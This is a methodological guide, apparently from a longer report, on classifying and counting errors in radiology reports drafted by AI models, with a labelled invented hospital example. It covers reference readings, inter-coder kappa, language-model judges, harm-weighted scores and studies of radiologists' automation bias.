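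The tester can check for anchoring in a similar way, by presenting the same evidence in two orders and seeing whether the diagnosis follows the evidence shown first. To check for availability bias, the tester can count how often the model gives the same wrong diagnosis for unrelated images. Without such a test, the coder should record only the behaviour, for example "kept the first diagnosis after a contrary biopsy", and leave the cause blank.

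## Running the classification from start to finish, with a worked example

The tests in the earlier sections explain individual errors. To turn those explanations into error rates, a team has to decide what counts as an error before it sees the model's output. The example in this section, including all its figures, is invented. A hospital collects 200 chest X-ray studies to find out what errors a model makes when it drafts reports.

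### Cases that match the intended use

The cases should come from the work the model will do, ideally as a consecutive series. Test collections often contain far more disease than is found in a clinic, which raises precision (the share of reported findings that are correct). Suppose a model reports an abnormality in 75% of abnormal films and 10% of normal ones. If half the films are abnormal, 88% of its positive reports are correct. If only a tenth are abnormal, the same model's positive reports are correct 45% of the time.

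The hospital therefore takes 200 consecutive studies, but such a series contains few unusual cases. Reddy, in *When Accuracy is Not Enough*, recommends reporting results separately for groups such as trauma patients X-rayed lying down, but only if each group is large enough. If 20 of the 200 films show such patients and the model errs on four, its true error rate in that group could be anywhere from 8% to 42%.

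### Fixing the reference reading

The original report is the easiest reference to obtain but, as with ReXVal, a model that reports a finding the original reader missed is marked wrong. If the model misses the finding too, the coder records no error.

Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026) show in *RADAR* how large this problem can be. They collected 50 abdominal CT examinations from a Seattle emergency department. For each one, a trainee had written a preliminary report and an attending radiologist (a fully qualified specialist) had then issued the final one. GPT-4o listed the differences between the two reports, and an attending radiologist corrected the list. A radiologist with ten years' experience then judged each of the 255 resulting edits against the scan.

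| Question | Judgement of the 255 edits |
|---|---|
| Does the scan support the edit? | 220 yes, 27 partly, 8 no or unnecessary |
| How serious was the discrepancy? | 184 negligible, 52 moderate, 19 critical |
| What kind of edit was it? | 171 additions, 55 corrections, 29 clarifications |

If a team had used the preliminary reports as its reference, it could have counted up to 171 hallucinations, more than three per scan, against a model that correctly included the added material. These reports are an extreme case because some were overnight "quick-look" reports, in which trainees concentrate on urgent findings and leave the rest for the morning. The high share of additions therefore doesn't show that the trainees failed to see what they left out.

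The final reports weren't perfect either, since the radiologist rejected eight of the edits and only partly accepted 27. So a difference from an expert's report isn't always an error. An advantage of Sun and colleagues' data is that the discrepancies arose in real work instead of being planted by researchers. But only one radiologist judged the edits, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed.

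A panel gives a more stable reference than one reader, but the best way to combine its opinions depends on the finding. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest films. The table gives the agreement between single readers from the two panels, and then between the panels under three rules for combining their readings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

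| Finding | Single readers | Majority of three | Any one of three | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Accepting a finding that any one reader reports works best for fractures, because disagreements about fractures usually arise when one reader overlooks a subtle break. For airspace opacity, this rule is no better than relying on a single reader, because readers see the same shadow but interpret it differently. No rule makes readings of nodules reliable. The two panels can also agree because both overlooked the same faint nodule, so a CT scan is a better reference where one exists.

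The hospital has three radiologists read every film without seeing the model's report. When the model and the panel disagree, another radiologist checks the film without knowing which of them reported the finding. This radiologist also checks a sample of the findings on which the model and panel agreed. Without that sample, the review could remove errors from the model's record but not add any. Findings on which experts reasonably differ go into a separate "disputed" group. If most of a model's apparent errors involve nodules or oedema, the team should consider whether the reference is wrong before attributing the errors to the model.

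### The unit, the request and repeated runs

Suppose a reference report says that the heart is enlarged, there is fluid both in and around the lungs, and the patient probably has heart failure. A model that leaves all this out has missed one sentence, three findings or one diagnosis, depending on what is counted. Counting sentences rewards terse writing, and counting diagnoses hides which observation was wrong.

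The finding is usually the best unit. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the smallest unit of a report to which a clinical consequence can attach". The paper's software uses a language model to split two reports into findings and match them. It can match "bilateral effusions" in one report to separate right and left effusions in the other. If a report puts a left effusion on the right, the software records one match with the wrong side, whereas a cruder count would record a miss and an unsupported finding.

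Findings can still be split too finely. In an automatic audit of 20 reports on which the software and radiologists differed most, the software had overcounted errors in 11. In four of those, it had split one clinical judgement into several findings.

By this unit, the hospital's 200 studies contain 320 reference findings. The model reports 300 findings, of which 240 match:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{240}{320} = 75\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{240}{300} = 80\%$$

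That leaves 80 misses and 60 unsupported findings, or 140 errors to classify.

The hospital also fixes the prompt, model version, image size, sampling settings, and whether the model receives the history and earlier scans. All of these should match clinical use. A supplier may update the model during the test, so the team reruns the first 20 studies at the end and checks that the error rate hasn't changed.

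Repeated runs show how much the output varies by chance. The main count should use one run per study, chosen in advance, because a radiologist will receive one draft. Treating five runs of 200 studies as 1,000 studies would make the confidence intervals less than half as wide as they should be if the runs are nearly identical.

### Coding without hindsight

Two coders now label the 140 errors independently, without knowing which model wrote the reports. But they know the correct answer, which makes a miss look more obvious than it was. Brady cites a 1993 study of earlier mammograms from patients later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers found signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms when they read them blind, and in 75% when they knew about the later findings. So nearly half of the cancers that looked visible in retrospect may have been visible only to someone who knew they were there.

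Hindsight inflates the count of under-reading, which covers only visible abnormalities, because a finding looks more visible to coders who know it is there. If they call almost all of the 80 misses "obvious", hindsight may be biasing them. To check, the hospital can mix the films in question with films that don't show the finding, and give them to radiologists who haven't seen the reference. Misses that these radiologists also overlook should get a separate label, such as "visible in retrospect".

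Even experienced radiologists often disagree about what counts as an error. In the RADPEER scoring system, a radiologist rates a colleague's earlier report from 1 (agreement) to 4. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 specialists used it to rate 25 cases from a hospital's quality assurance file. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.11, or 0.20 when the researchers reduced the scale to two grades. In 20 of the 25 cases, the raters disagreed about whether there was any discrepancy. However, a single dissenter among the 21 was enough to count as disagreement, and someone had already questioned every case in the file.

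Routine peer review also finds fewer discrepancies than blinded research. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* contrasts its low rates with disagreement of 30% or more in blinded studies. Some writers attribute the gap to a reluctance to criticise colleagues, but the larger share of abnormal films in research collections may explain part of it, as it did for Garland's figures. Radiologists may be less reluctant to criticise a model, which is a reason to hide the source of each report in a study that compares models with people.

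### Measuring agreement between coders

Kappa corrects the observed agreement, $p_o$, for the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60$$

The hospital's coders gave the same label to 112 of the 140 errors (80%). Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each label, and here it was 50%. If one label had been common enough to raise chance agreement to 75%, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.20.

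*TransXplainRRG* (2026) reports that two radiologists gave the same error grade to 79% of a set of generated reports, but their kappa was low because most of the reports had no errors. On another question, they gave every report the same label, so their agreement was 100% but kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A team should therefore publish the raw agreement and the number of times each coder used each label, as well as kappa.

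Published agreement figures for generated reports vary with the task. The radiologists in *TransXplainRRG* reached a weighted kappa of 0.45 when they sorted reports by risk. In *RadJEPA* (2026), two annotators reached 0.91 when they scored 500 reports from 0 to 5 for overall quality. The kappa used there penalises near-misses lightly, and it is easier to agree that a report is poor than on what is wrong with it. Agreement also depends on the finding. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), kappa between individual radiologists and the majority ranged from 0.81 for hiatal hernia to 0.48 for airspace opacity. These figures overstate agreement because each radiologist's own vote counted towards the majority.

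The hospital's kappa covers the labels for errors that the team had already listed. If the coders have to find the errors themselves, ordinary kappa doesn't work, because nobody can count the errors that both coders correctly left off their lists. Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, derived a version for this situation:

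$$\kappa_{\text{free}} = \frac{2d}{2d + b + c}$$

Here $d$ is the number of errors on both lists, and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers on only the first list and only the second. If one coder lists 130 errors, the other lists 120, and 100 appear on both lists, the result is $200/250$, or 0.80.

### Reconciling labels and adding causes

The coders discuss the 28 errors they labeled differently, and a third person decides any they can't resolve. The team also keeps the original labels, because agreement after discussion is 100% by design and can't be used to judge how clear the categories were.

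Assigning every error a single cause hides the cases that have more than one. Duggan and colleagues sorted disagreements between radiologists by whether they arose in detecting something, deciding whether it was significant or naming it. Disagreements about fractures arose only in detection, but those about nodules arose in all three. A model's missed nodule can likewise have two causes, such as a reduced image and a narrow prompt. If coders agree on what went wrong but repeatedly disagree on why, they may each be picking a different one of two real causes. Coders can avoid this by giving each error one outcome label and as many causes as the tests support. The percentages for the causes may then add up to more than 100%.

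The hospital next tests what caused the 60 unsupported findings. When it sends the same requests without the images, 24 of the findings persist, and it labels those as fabrications. The other 36 may be over-reading, but they stay unresolved until the hospital has swapped the films.

When asked directly about the 80 missed findings, the model answers "yes" for 50. It also answers "yes" for 16 of 80 comparable films without the finding. After the correction for guessing, about 43 of the misses count as recovered by direct questioning.

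The correction gives a total, but it can't identify which seven or so of the 50 "yes" answers were lucky guesses. The coder should write "yes when asked directly" in each error's record and give the corrected total of 43 only in the summary.

### Language models as judges

Coding errors by hand is slow, so many teams give the draft and the reference report to a language model and ask it to list the errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which language-model judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. These figures depend on what counts as agreement. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

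Judges tend to treat harmless differences as errors. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 200 pairs of reports with clinically significant differences and 200 pairs with only harmless ones. GPT-5.1 flagged 98.5% of the significant pairs but correctly passed only 42.5% of the harmless pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more balanced, at 91.5% and 84.0%. Asking the models to identify the differences first and judge their significance in a second step raised GPT-5.1's pass rate on the harmless pairs to 69.5% but lowered Claude's to 51.0%.

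LLM judges also miscount errors. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) found that most judges reported too many errors when radiologists had counted fewer than six in a report, and too few when radiologists had counted more. The judges also undercounted omissions when a report contained more than one. This miscounting makes the difference between good and bad models look smaller than it is.

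Newer judges have not solved the problem. Corbière and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra was not clearly a better judge than Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that a hospital can run itself. Judges that ranked reports about equally well still found different numbers of errors in the same set of reports, from 1.40 to 1.62 per report. Two models can therefore be compared only if the same judge scores both.

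Access to the scan doesn't necessarily make a judge reliable. Sun and colleagues gave older Gemini and Qwen models the CT images and asked whether each edit was right. The best setup matched the radiologist on 80% of the 153 real edits in the test set, while always answering "agree" would have matched on 86%.

For now, a judge is most useful for proposing a list of differences for people to check. Three radiologists reviewed the decisions that Corbière and colleagues' software made on 60 studies. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but upheld only 75 of the 100 it had called significant. Both figures may be too high because the radiologists saw the software's decisions before making their own.

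### Grading harm

Radiologists, too, agree less about which errors matter than about which exist. Corbière and colleagues had a language model plant errors in CT reports, all of them meant to be clinically significant. Two radiologists then checked each report. Of the errors they logged, they rated only 29% as significant, close to the 28% of Sun and colleagues' real edits that addressed a moderate or critical discrepancy. When the researchers ranked the reports by each radiologist's error count, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant errors.

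Written rules that take the patient into account can help. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) gives a finding a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change care without being urgent, 0.25 if it is minor and 0 if it is expected or benign. A finding's weight can change with the patient's age and the reason for the examination. Weighted error counts matched radiologists' counts of significant errors more closely than unweighted counts did (correlations of 0.77–0.80, compared with 0.72–0.74). This supports weighting errors by harm in general, but it doesn't show that an urgent error is exactly twice as bad as a non-urgent one that would change care.

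The hospital uses these weights to compare its model, A, with a second model, B, on the same 200 studies.

| Harm grade | Weight | Errors by model A | Errors by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Would change care, not urgent | 0.5 | 40 | 36 |
| Minor | 0.25 | 50 | 70 |
| Expected or benign | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| *All errors* | | *140* | *160* |
| *Harm score* | | *42.5* | *39.5* |

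Model A makes fewer errors, but model B has the lower harm score because it makes fewer urgent ones. If the hospital doubles the weight for minor errors to 0.5, model A has the lower score, at 55 to model B's 57. The two models tie at a weight of 0.4.

Neither lead is reliable. If the errors are independent, the difference in the number of errors is 20 with a margin of error of about 34, and the difference in harm scores is 3 with a margin of about 12. Harm scores depend heavily on a few urgent errors, so the hospital would need many more studies to rank the models by harm.

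Weights have the same effect on real results. Corbière and colleagues compared 41 combinations of CT model and dataset with a fixed normal report, used regardless of what the scan showed, and counted only significant errors. Only two combinations clearly beat the fixed report when missed and unsupported findings had equal weight, but 13 did when an unsupported finding counted a quarter as much as a miss.

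### Reporting rates with intervals

The hospital publishes the counts as well as the percentages, so that readers can recalculate them.

| Measure | Count | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 240 of 320 | 75% | 70–79% |
| Precision | 240 of 300 | 80% | 75–84% |
| Misses recovered by a direct question | about 43 of 80 | 53% | 39–67% |
| Unsupported findings that persist without the image | 24 of 60 | 40% | 29–53% |
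| Agreement between coders (kappa) | 112 of 140 labels | 0.60 | 0.47–0.73 |

These intervals treat every finding as independent, but findings in the same study often share a fate. One blurred film, for example, can cause several misses. With an average of $m$ findings per study and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the interval widens by a factor of roughly

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If half of the 200 studies are normal, the 320 findings come from the other 100, an average of 3.2 per study. A correlation of 0.3 then widens the interval for sensitivity by 29%, to about 69–81%. The team can also find the interval without estimating the correlation. It can draw 200 studies at random from its own 200, allowing repeats and keeping each study's findings together, and recalculate sensitivity. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the interval.

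## Which model errors radiologists catch and which they pass on

The error rates in the last section are for drafts written by a model. The errors that reach the patient also depend on the radiologist who edits and signs the draft. Radiologists can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs.

### Wrong results given on purpose

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs four times, months apart, and decide each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the films showed a lung cancer. The radiologists had no help in the first session. In the other three, they saw the word "normal" or "abnormal" with each film and believed that an AI program had supplied it. One of the researchers had actually chosen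 the labels and made 12 of them wrong, marking four cancers "normal" and eight clear films "abnormal". The analysis covers five of the radiologists, because the sixth doubted that the labels came from an AI.

| Session | Missed cancers, on the 4 films wrongly labelled normal (%) | False alarms, on the 8 films wrongly labelled abnormal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7 | 51.4 |
| AI result, kept in the patient's record | 33.0 | 86.0 |
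| AI result, deleted afterwards | 26.7 | 80.5 |
| AI result, kept, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7 | 80.5 |

Both kinds of wrong result misled the readers. The estimates are rough because each figure in the first column is based on 20 readings and each in the second on 40. The 33.0% could be anywhere from 21% to 47%.

With the result kept in the record, misses rose by 30 percentage points and false alarms by 35, which looks like a tie. But the readers had already called about half of the eight clear films abnormal without any AI result, so they had fewer correct decisions to lose. If $b$ is the error rate without the output and $a$ the rate with it, the share of correct decisions that the wrong output overturned is

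$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

This gives 31% for the false "normal" labels and 71% for the false "abnormal" ones. (It assumes that wrong output never rescued a reader who would otherwise have erred.)

Some studies label individual responses as automation bias without accounting for how often readers err without AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, applies the label whenever a response matches the AI's wrong suggestion. By that rule, 86% of the readings of Bernstein's clear films would count as automation bias, although 51% would have been wrong anyway.

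The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the other well-known experiment, by Dratsch and co-workers (2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Experience of the readers | Correct ratings, right suggestion (%) | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion (%) |
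|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so the drop combines the harm from a bad suggestion with the help from a good one. They also pool suggestions that were too high with ones that were too low, so they don't show whether omissions or false findings do more damage.

Experience made a larger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. When the AI software marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage is based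 on only 30 readings.

Part of this effect may not be specific to AI. In an experiment by Gaube and co-workers, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice lowered accuracy whether readers believed it came from a person or an AI. A hospital that replaces a trainee's preliminary report with a model's draft may therefore be replacing one source of misleading advice with another.

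### Second readers who saw the first reader's marks

Researchers chose the errors planted in these experiments. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) instead used the real errors of a commercial mammography program and of five radiologists. The program draws boxes and writes no text, so it is not a VLM. Four other radiologists each reviewed the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman, they saw boxes from a first reader, randomly assigned to be the program or one of the five radiologists. They could accept the boxes, dismiss them or add their own. The four radiologists made one decision per breast, for a total of 1,760 decisions.

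| First reader's result | Decisions | Correct after the second reading | Wrong after the second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) | 32 |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) | 201 |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 303 (96%) | 13 |
| Correctly reported no cancer | 998 | 943 (94%) | 55 |

The second readers corrected 49% of the false alarms and 38% of the misses. The usual argument about omissions predicts a gap in this direction, but the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, and more after accounting for the fact that four people judged the same breasts. The table also pools human and AI first readers.

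The program had marked all 13 cancers lost at the second reading. With the program as first reader, the final sensitivity was 85.2%, or about 27 missed cancers if half of the 368 decisions about cancers fell in that arm. So in nearly half of those misses, the radiologist dismissed a cancer that the program had marked, which is the opposite of the error automation bias would produce.

The program's many false alarms may explain why the second readers distrusted it. Its specificity was 71.5% on its own, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers, and the second readers knew its theoretical performance. They raised its specificity to 79.5%. (The paper's abstract gives 79.5% as the program's own figure, but the results section shows it was reached after the second reading.) When the first opinion was wrong, the second readers' odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high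 if that opinion came from the program rather than a human. This difference came mainly from false alarms.

How often the radiologists dismissed a false alarm depended on what the program had marked as cancer. They dismissed 63% of the boxes around coarse, benign calcium deposits, 46% of those around fine deposits and only 21% of those around benign masses. Two experts who reviewed the boxes found no visible abnormality in 23 of the 304 false positives (8%). The other 92% were cases of over-reading, so the study provides little evidence about how well radiologists catch fabrication.

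The results do not apply directly to screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer and readers may be less alert. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the program.

### Errors planted in written reports

With a draft report, the radiologist has to check sentences as well as places in an image. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which Gertz and co-workers planted errors in 200 reports and measured how many of them readers caught. The errors were omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of them, other radiologists and residents caught 80.0%, and GPT-4 caught 82.7%.

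These rates measure proofreading, since the readers worked from the text. Without the images, a reader can spot an omission only if the text contains a sign of it, such as a conclusion without a matching finding. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* defines an "omission" as a finding that appears in one section of the report but not the other, which excludes a nodule that the draft never mentions. A high catch rate for omissions in such a study is therefore not evidence that radiologists catch under-reading.

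Corbière and colleagues had a language model plant errors in CT reports, and four radiologists logged 1,582 errors between them. Of these, 57% were hallucinations, 14% concerned the degree of certainty and 9% were omissions. These shares depend on how many errors of each kind the model planted, so they don't measure how often radiologists caught each kind. The radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations clinically insignificant, because an added finding is often benign. A checker who removes many false findings may therefore prevent less harm than one would expect from the count.

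When a report contained more errors, the radiologists also logged a smaller share of them. They logged 1.3 errors per reading in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 with three or four, and 4.2 with five to seven. If the groups averaged 1.5, 3.5 and 6 errors, the share fell from 87% to 77% to 70%, as expected if the checking radiologists were subject to satisfaction of search.

Radiologists can restore missing findings when they check a draft methodically. In *MAIRA-2* (2024), a radiologist reviewed 20 of the model's reports phrase by phrase and made 25 corrections. Fifteen added missing findings, including the only two corrections that could have significantly affected the patient. But this was one radiologist, checking far more slowly than a busy department allows, and the corrections don't show what the radiologist overlooked.

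To compare the two directly, researchers would introduce omissions and false findings of similar subtlety into draft reports and have radiologists edit the drafts while viewing the scans. Other radiologists would read the same scans without a draft, as a baseline. If the true correction rates were 38% and 49%, as in the mammography study, the experiment would need about 350 errors of each kind to detect the difference with 80% power.

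### Drafts in clinical use

The largest published deployment was at Northwestern, a system of 12 hospitals. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 radiographs that radiologists reported using a model's draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using the model. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the model showed no such change over the same period.

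Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the final reports, half from each period, without knowing which had started as drafts. They found no difference in clinical accuracy or in errors of omission, extraneous content or context. This is the best evidence from practice that drafting doesn't add misses or false findings. But the reviewers rated only the finished reports, so their ratings don't show how many errors the drafts contained or how many the radiologists caught. The model might have prevented some errors and caused as many others. Agreement among the reviewers was only fair, which makes a small difference harder to detect.

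Radiologists later added corrections to 16 reports from before the deployment and 17 from after it. With so few corrections, the true rate could have roughly halved or doubled after the deployment. The corrections also cover only errors that somebody noticed. Radiologists corrected 0.13% of the reports, but the everyday error rate is 3–5%, so they corrected perhaps one error in 30.

The Northwestern team also tested whether the drafts could be used to flag an unexpected pneumothorax. According to the radiologists' final reports, 33 patients had one, and the system had flagged 24 of them. In eight of the other nine, the radiologist described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft reported no significant pneumothorax. So the drafts tended to omit findings that are also difficult for people. These figures exclude any pneumothorax that both the model and the radiologist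 missed.

On November 30, 2026, Aidoc released results for First Read, its software for drafting whole reports (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which ones colleagues had written with First Read.

| Measure | With First Read (%) | Without First Read (%) |
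|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0 | 94.5 |
| CT: clinically significant discrepancy | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2 | 93.9 |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant discrepancy | 3.3 | 4.8 |

These would be large improvements, with 45% fewer significant discrepancies on CT and 31% fewer on chest X-rays. Aidoc describes the study as preliminary and has an interest in the outcome. Unless cases were randomly assigned to have a draft, radiologists may have used First Read for easier scans. The figures also combine misses with false findings. The reviewers called 79–87% of their disagreements significant, compared with 28% in the study by Sun and colleagues, so they may have recorded mainly the disagreements they considered important. First Read is still investigational, although Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the US Food and Drug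 Administration had given it a designation intended to speed up development and review.

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that a model's help can outweigh its harm. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts wrote better reports than those who wrote from scratch (average quality scores of 4.36 and 4.12). Their scores also varied less, which is consistent with the drafts mostly preventing very poor reports.

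The second, *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, gives enough detail to tell how often a model's suggestions corrected radiologists and how often they misled them. A language model read the written findings of 500 brain MRI examinations and suggested a diagnosis for each. On average, radiologists working alone were right in 386 cases and wrong in 114. With the model's suggestions, they corrected 104 of the 114 errors but changed 24 of the 386 correct answers (6%) to wrong ones. Because the model worked from findings that a radiologist had already written, the study covers errors of interpretation but can't show whether radiologists notice when a model misses a finding.

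### Whether corrections use up the time saved

Yesil (October 2026) wrote in *AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads* that clinicians use the time the software saves them to correct its mistakes. Yesil's source, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026), is a systematic review of 101 studies that reaches a more cautious conclusion. It found mixed effects on time and rated none of the studies as having a low risk of bias.

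Yesil presents results from two studies as if they came from one brain MRI study. In one, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds. In the other, a 2024 study of several types of scan, radiologists took 18.3 seconds to edit model-written impressions (the summary at the end of a report), compared with 12.2 seconds for the radiologist baseline, and changed about 12 words instead of 6. The studies involved different tasks and readers, so we can't subtract the extra editing time from the reading time saved. Editing time also excludes the time radiologists save by not writing the impression themselves.

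At Northwestern, documentation took 29 seconds less per study with the drafts, including the time radiologists spent on corrections. The median number of word changes was 31% of the draft's length for chest films and 63% for other radiographs. So drafts can save time even when radiologists edit them heavily, at least for plain radiographs.

The burden also depends on how many errors the drafts contain. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023) found 0.41 errors per AI report on the abnormal films of one collection, compared with 0.13 per radiologist's report. On a second collection, the AI reports had slightly fewer errors than the radiologists' (0.12 compared with 0.15). In a chest X-ray study that Huang, Zhu and Ni review, readers found false positives in 11.3% of ratings of AI reports and 9.7% of ratings of radiologists' reports, and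 missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively.

False findings take up radiologists' time even when they reject every one. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to track down each detection and decide whether it is true.

### Are omissions harder to catch?

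Many people expect radiologists to catch false findings more easily than omissions. A sentence about a nodule in the right upper lobe gives the radiologist a place to look, while a missing sentence does not. The next table shows the share of correct decisions that wrong output overturned in each experiment. The second row comes from an older study by Alberdi and co-workers, cited by Bernstein and colleagues, that used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms.

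| Experiment | Overturned by an omission (%) | Overturned by a false finding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, chest radiographs, result kept | 31 | 71 |
| Alberdi, mammograms | 54 | – |
| Aneurysms, inexperienced readers | – | 63 |
| Aneurysms, moderately experienced readers | – | 22 |
| Aneurysms, very experienced readers | – | 0 |

Alberdi's group found that when the software failed to mark a cancer, 21% of its users reported the cancer, compared with 46% of readers who worked without it. The two groups were made up of different readers, so the software may not account for the whole difference.

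Only Bernstein's experiment measured both kinds of error in the same readers, and there false findings raised the error rate more than omissions did. The ranking reverses when the effect is measured in odds. The odds of an error rose about 18-fold after a false "normal" and 6-fold after a false "abnormal", because the missed cancers were easy for readers to spot unaided, while unaided readers misread the eight clear films half the time. A fair comparison needs omissions and false findings of equal difficulty, which this experiment did not have.

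The experiment does test whether a false finding is easy to reject because the radiologist knows where to look. If so, drawing a box around it should help. The box lowered false alarms only from 86.0% to 80.5%, a difference that chance could explain. Misses on films wrongly labelled normal fell more clearly, from 33.0% to 20.7%, although these films had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other films left the readers more attention for these. Practice could also explain the drop, because the session with boxes always came last.

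A radiologist who knows where to look can still accept a false finding if something there resembles disease. The mammography readers knew exactly where the program had marked each benign mass, and they still accepted about four in five of those marks. Showing the location probably helps more with fabrication, where the radiologist finds nothing at the spot, than with over-reading. It also wouldn't always help a radiologist catch an omitted finding, since Kundel's radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed.

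Bernstein's task also made omissions unusually easy to catch. The readers had one question about each film, so they searched for a lung lesion regardless of the label. Someone who edits a full report has to consider every structure in the image, and a fluent draft may give the impression that someone already has. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* offers some indirect support for this. When residents changed only their confidence after seeing AI output, they did so mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The paper suggests that this may reflect passive reassurance rather than a second look at the image.

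In *Navigating the Spectrum*, AI alone marked 1.7 times as many positive findings on chest X-rays as radiologists who used it, so the radiologists must have rejected at least 41% of its findings. This doesn't show how many of those rejections were right. Together, the data support a limited version of the argument, that radiologists let through a large share of both kinds of error and that misses may be somewhat harder to correct. They do not show that a radiologist can be relied on to remove false findings.

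### Whether people and models err on the same cases

A radiologist can correct a model's miss only by seeing what the model did not, so checking works best when the two err on different cases. If a model misses a share $m$ of findings and the radiologist misses a share $h$, the share that both miss is

$$mh + \rho\sqrt{m(1-m)\,h(1-h)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each misses 20%. With no correlation, 4% of findings escape both. With a correlation of 0.3 the share is 8.8%, and if they miss exactly the same findings it is 20%, so checking achieves nothing.

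In Sossavi and colleagues' counts, the first readers missed 52 of 368 cancers and the second readers missed 45. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 6 of the same cancers, but they both missed 32, which works out to a correlation of about 0.6. The correlation for false alarms was about 0.5. These correlations arise both because some cancers are hard for everyone and because the second readers had seen the first readers' marks. Having the second readers read the same mammograms without the marks would separate the two causes.

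The paper also reports that subtle asymmetries made up 4 of the 15 cancers missed by at least one human first reader and none of the 8 missed by the program. These counts don't fit the paper's other results. The human first reader with the highest specificity had a sensitivity of 81.5%, so that reader alone missed about 17 of the 95 cancers, more than the 15 reported for all five first readers combined.

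Cases that people find easy provide clearer evidence that a model's errors differ from radiologists' errors. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, more than 90% of the 26 radiologists correctly diagnosed each of 148 radiographs. An AI program got 14 of these wrong, missing 4 of the 71 abnormal films and raising false alarms on 10 of the 77 normal ones. One of the misses was Paget's disease of the pelvis, which the developers had not trained the program to identify. Almost any radiologist reading independently would have caught these errors.

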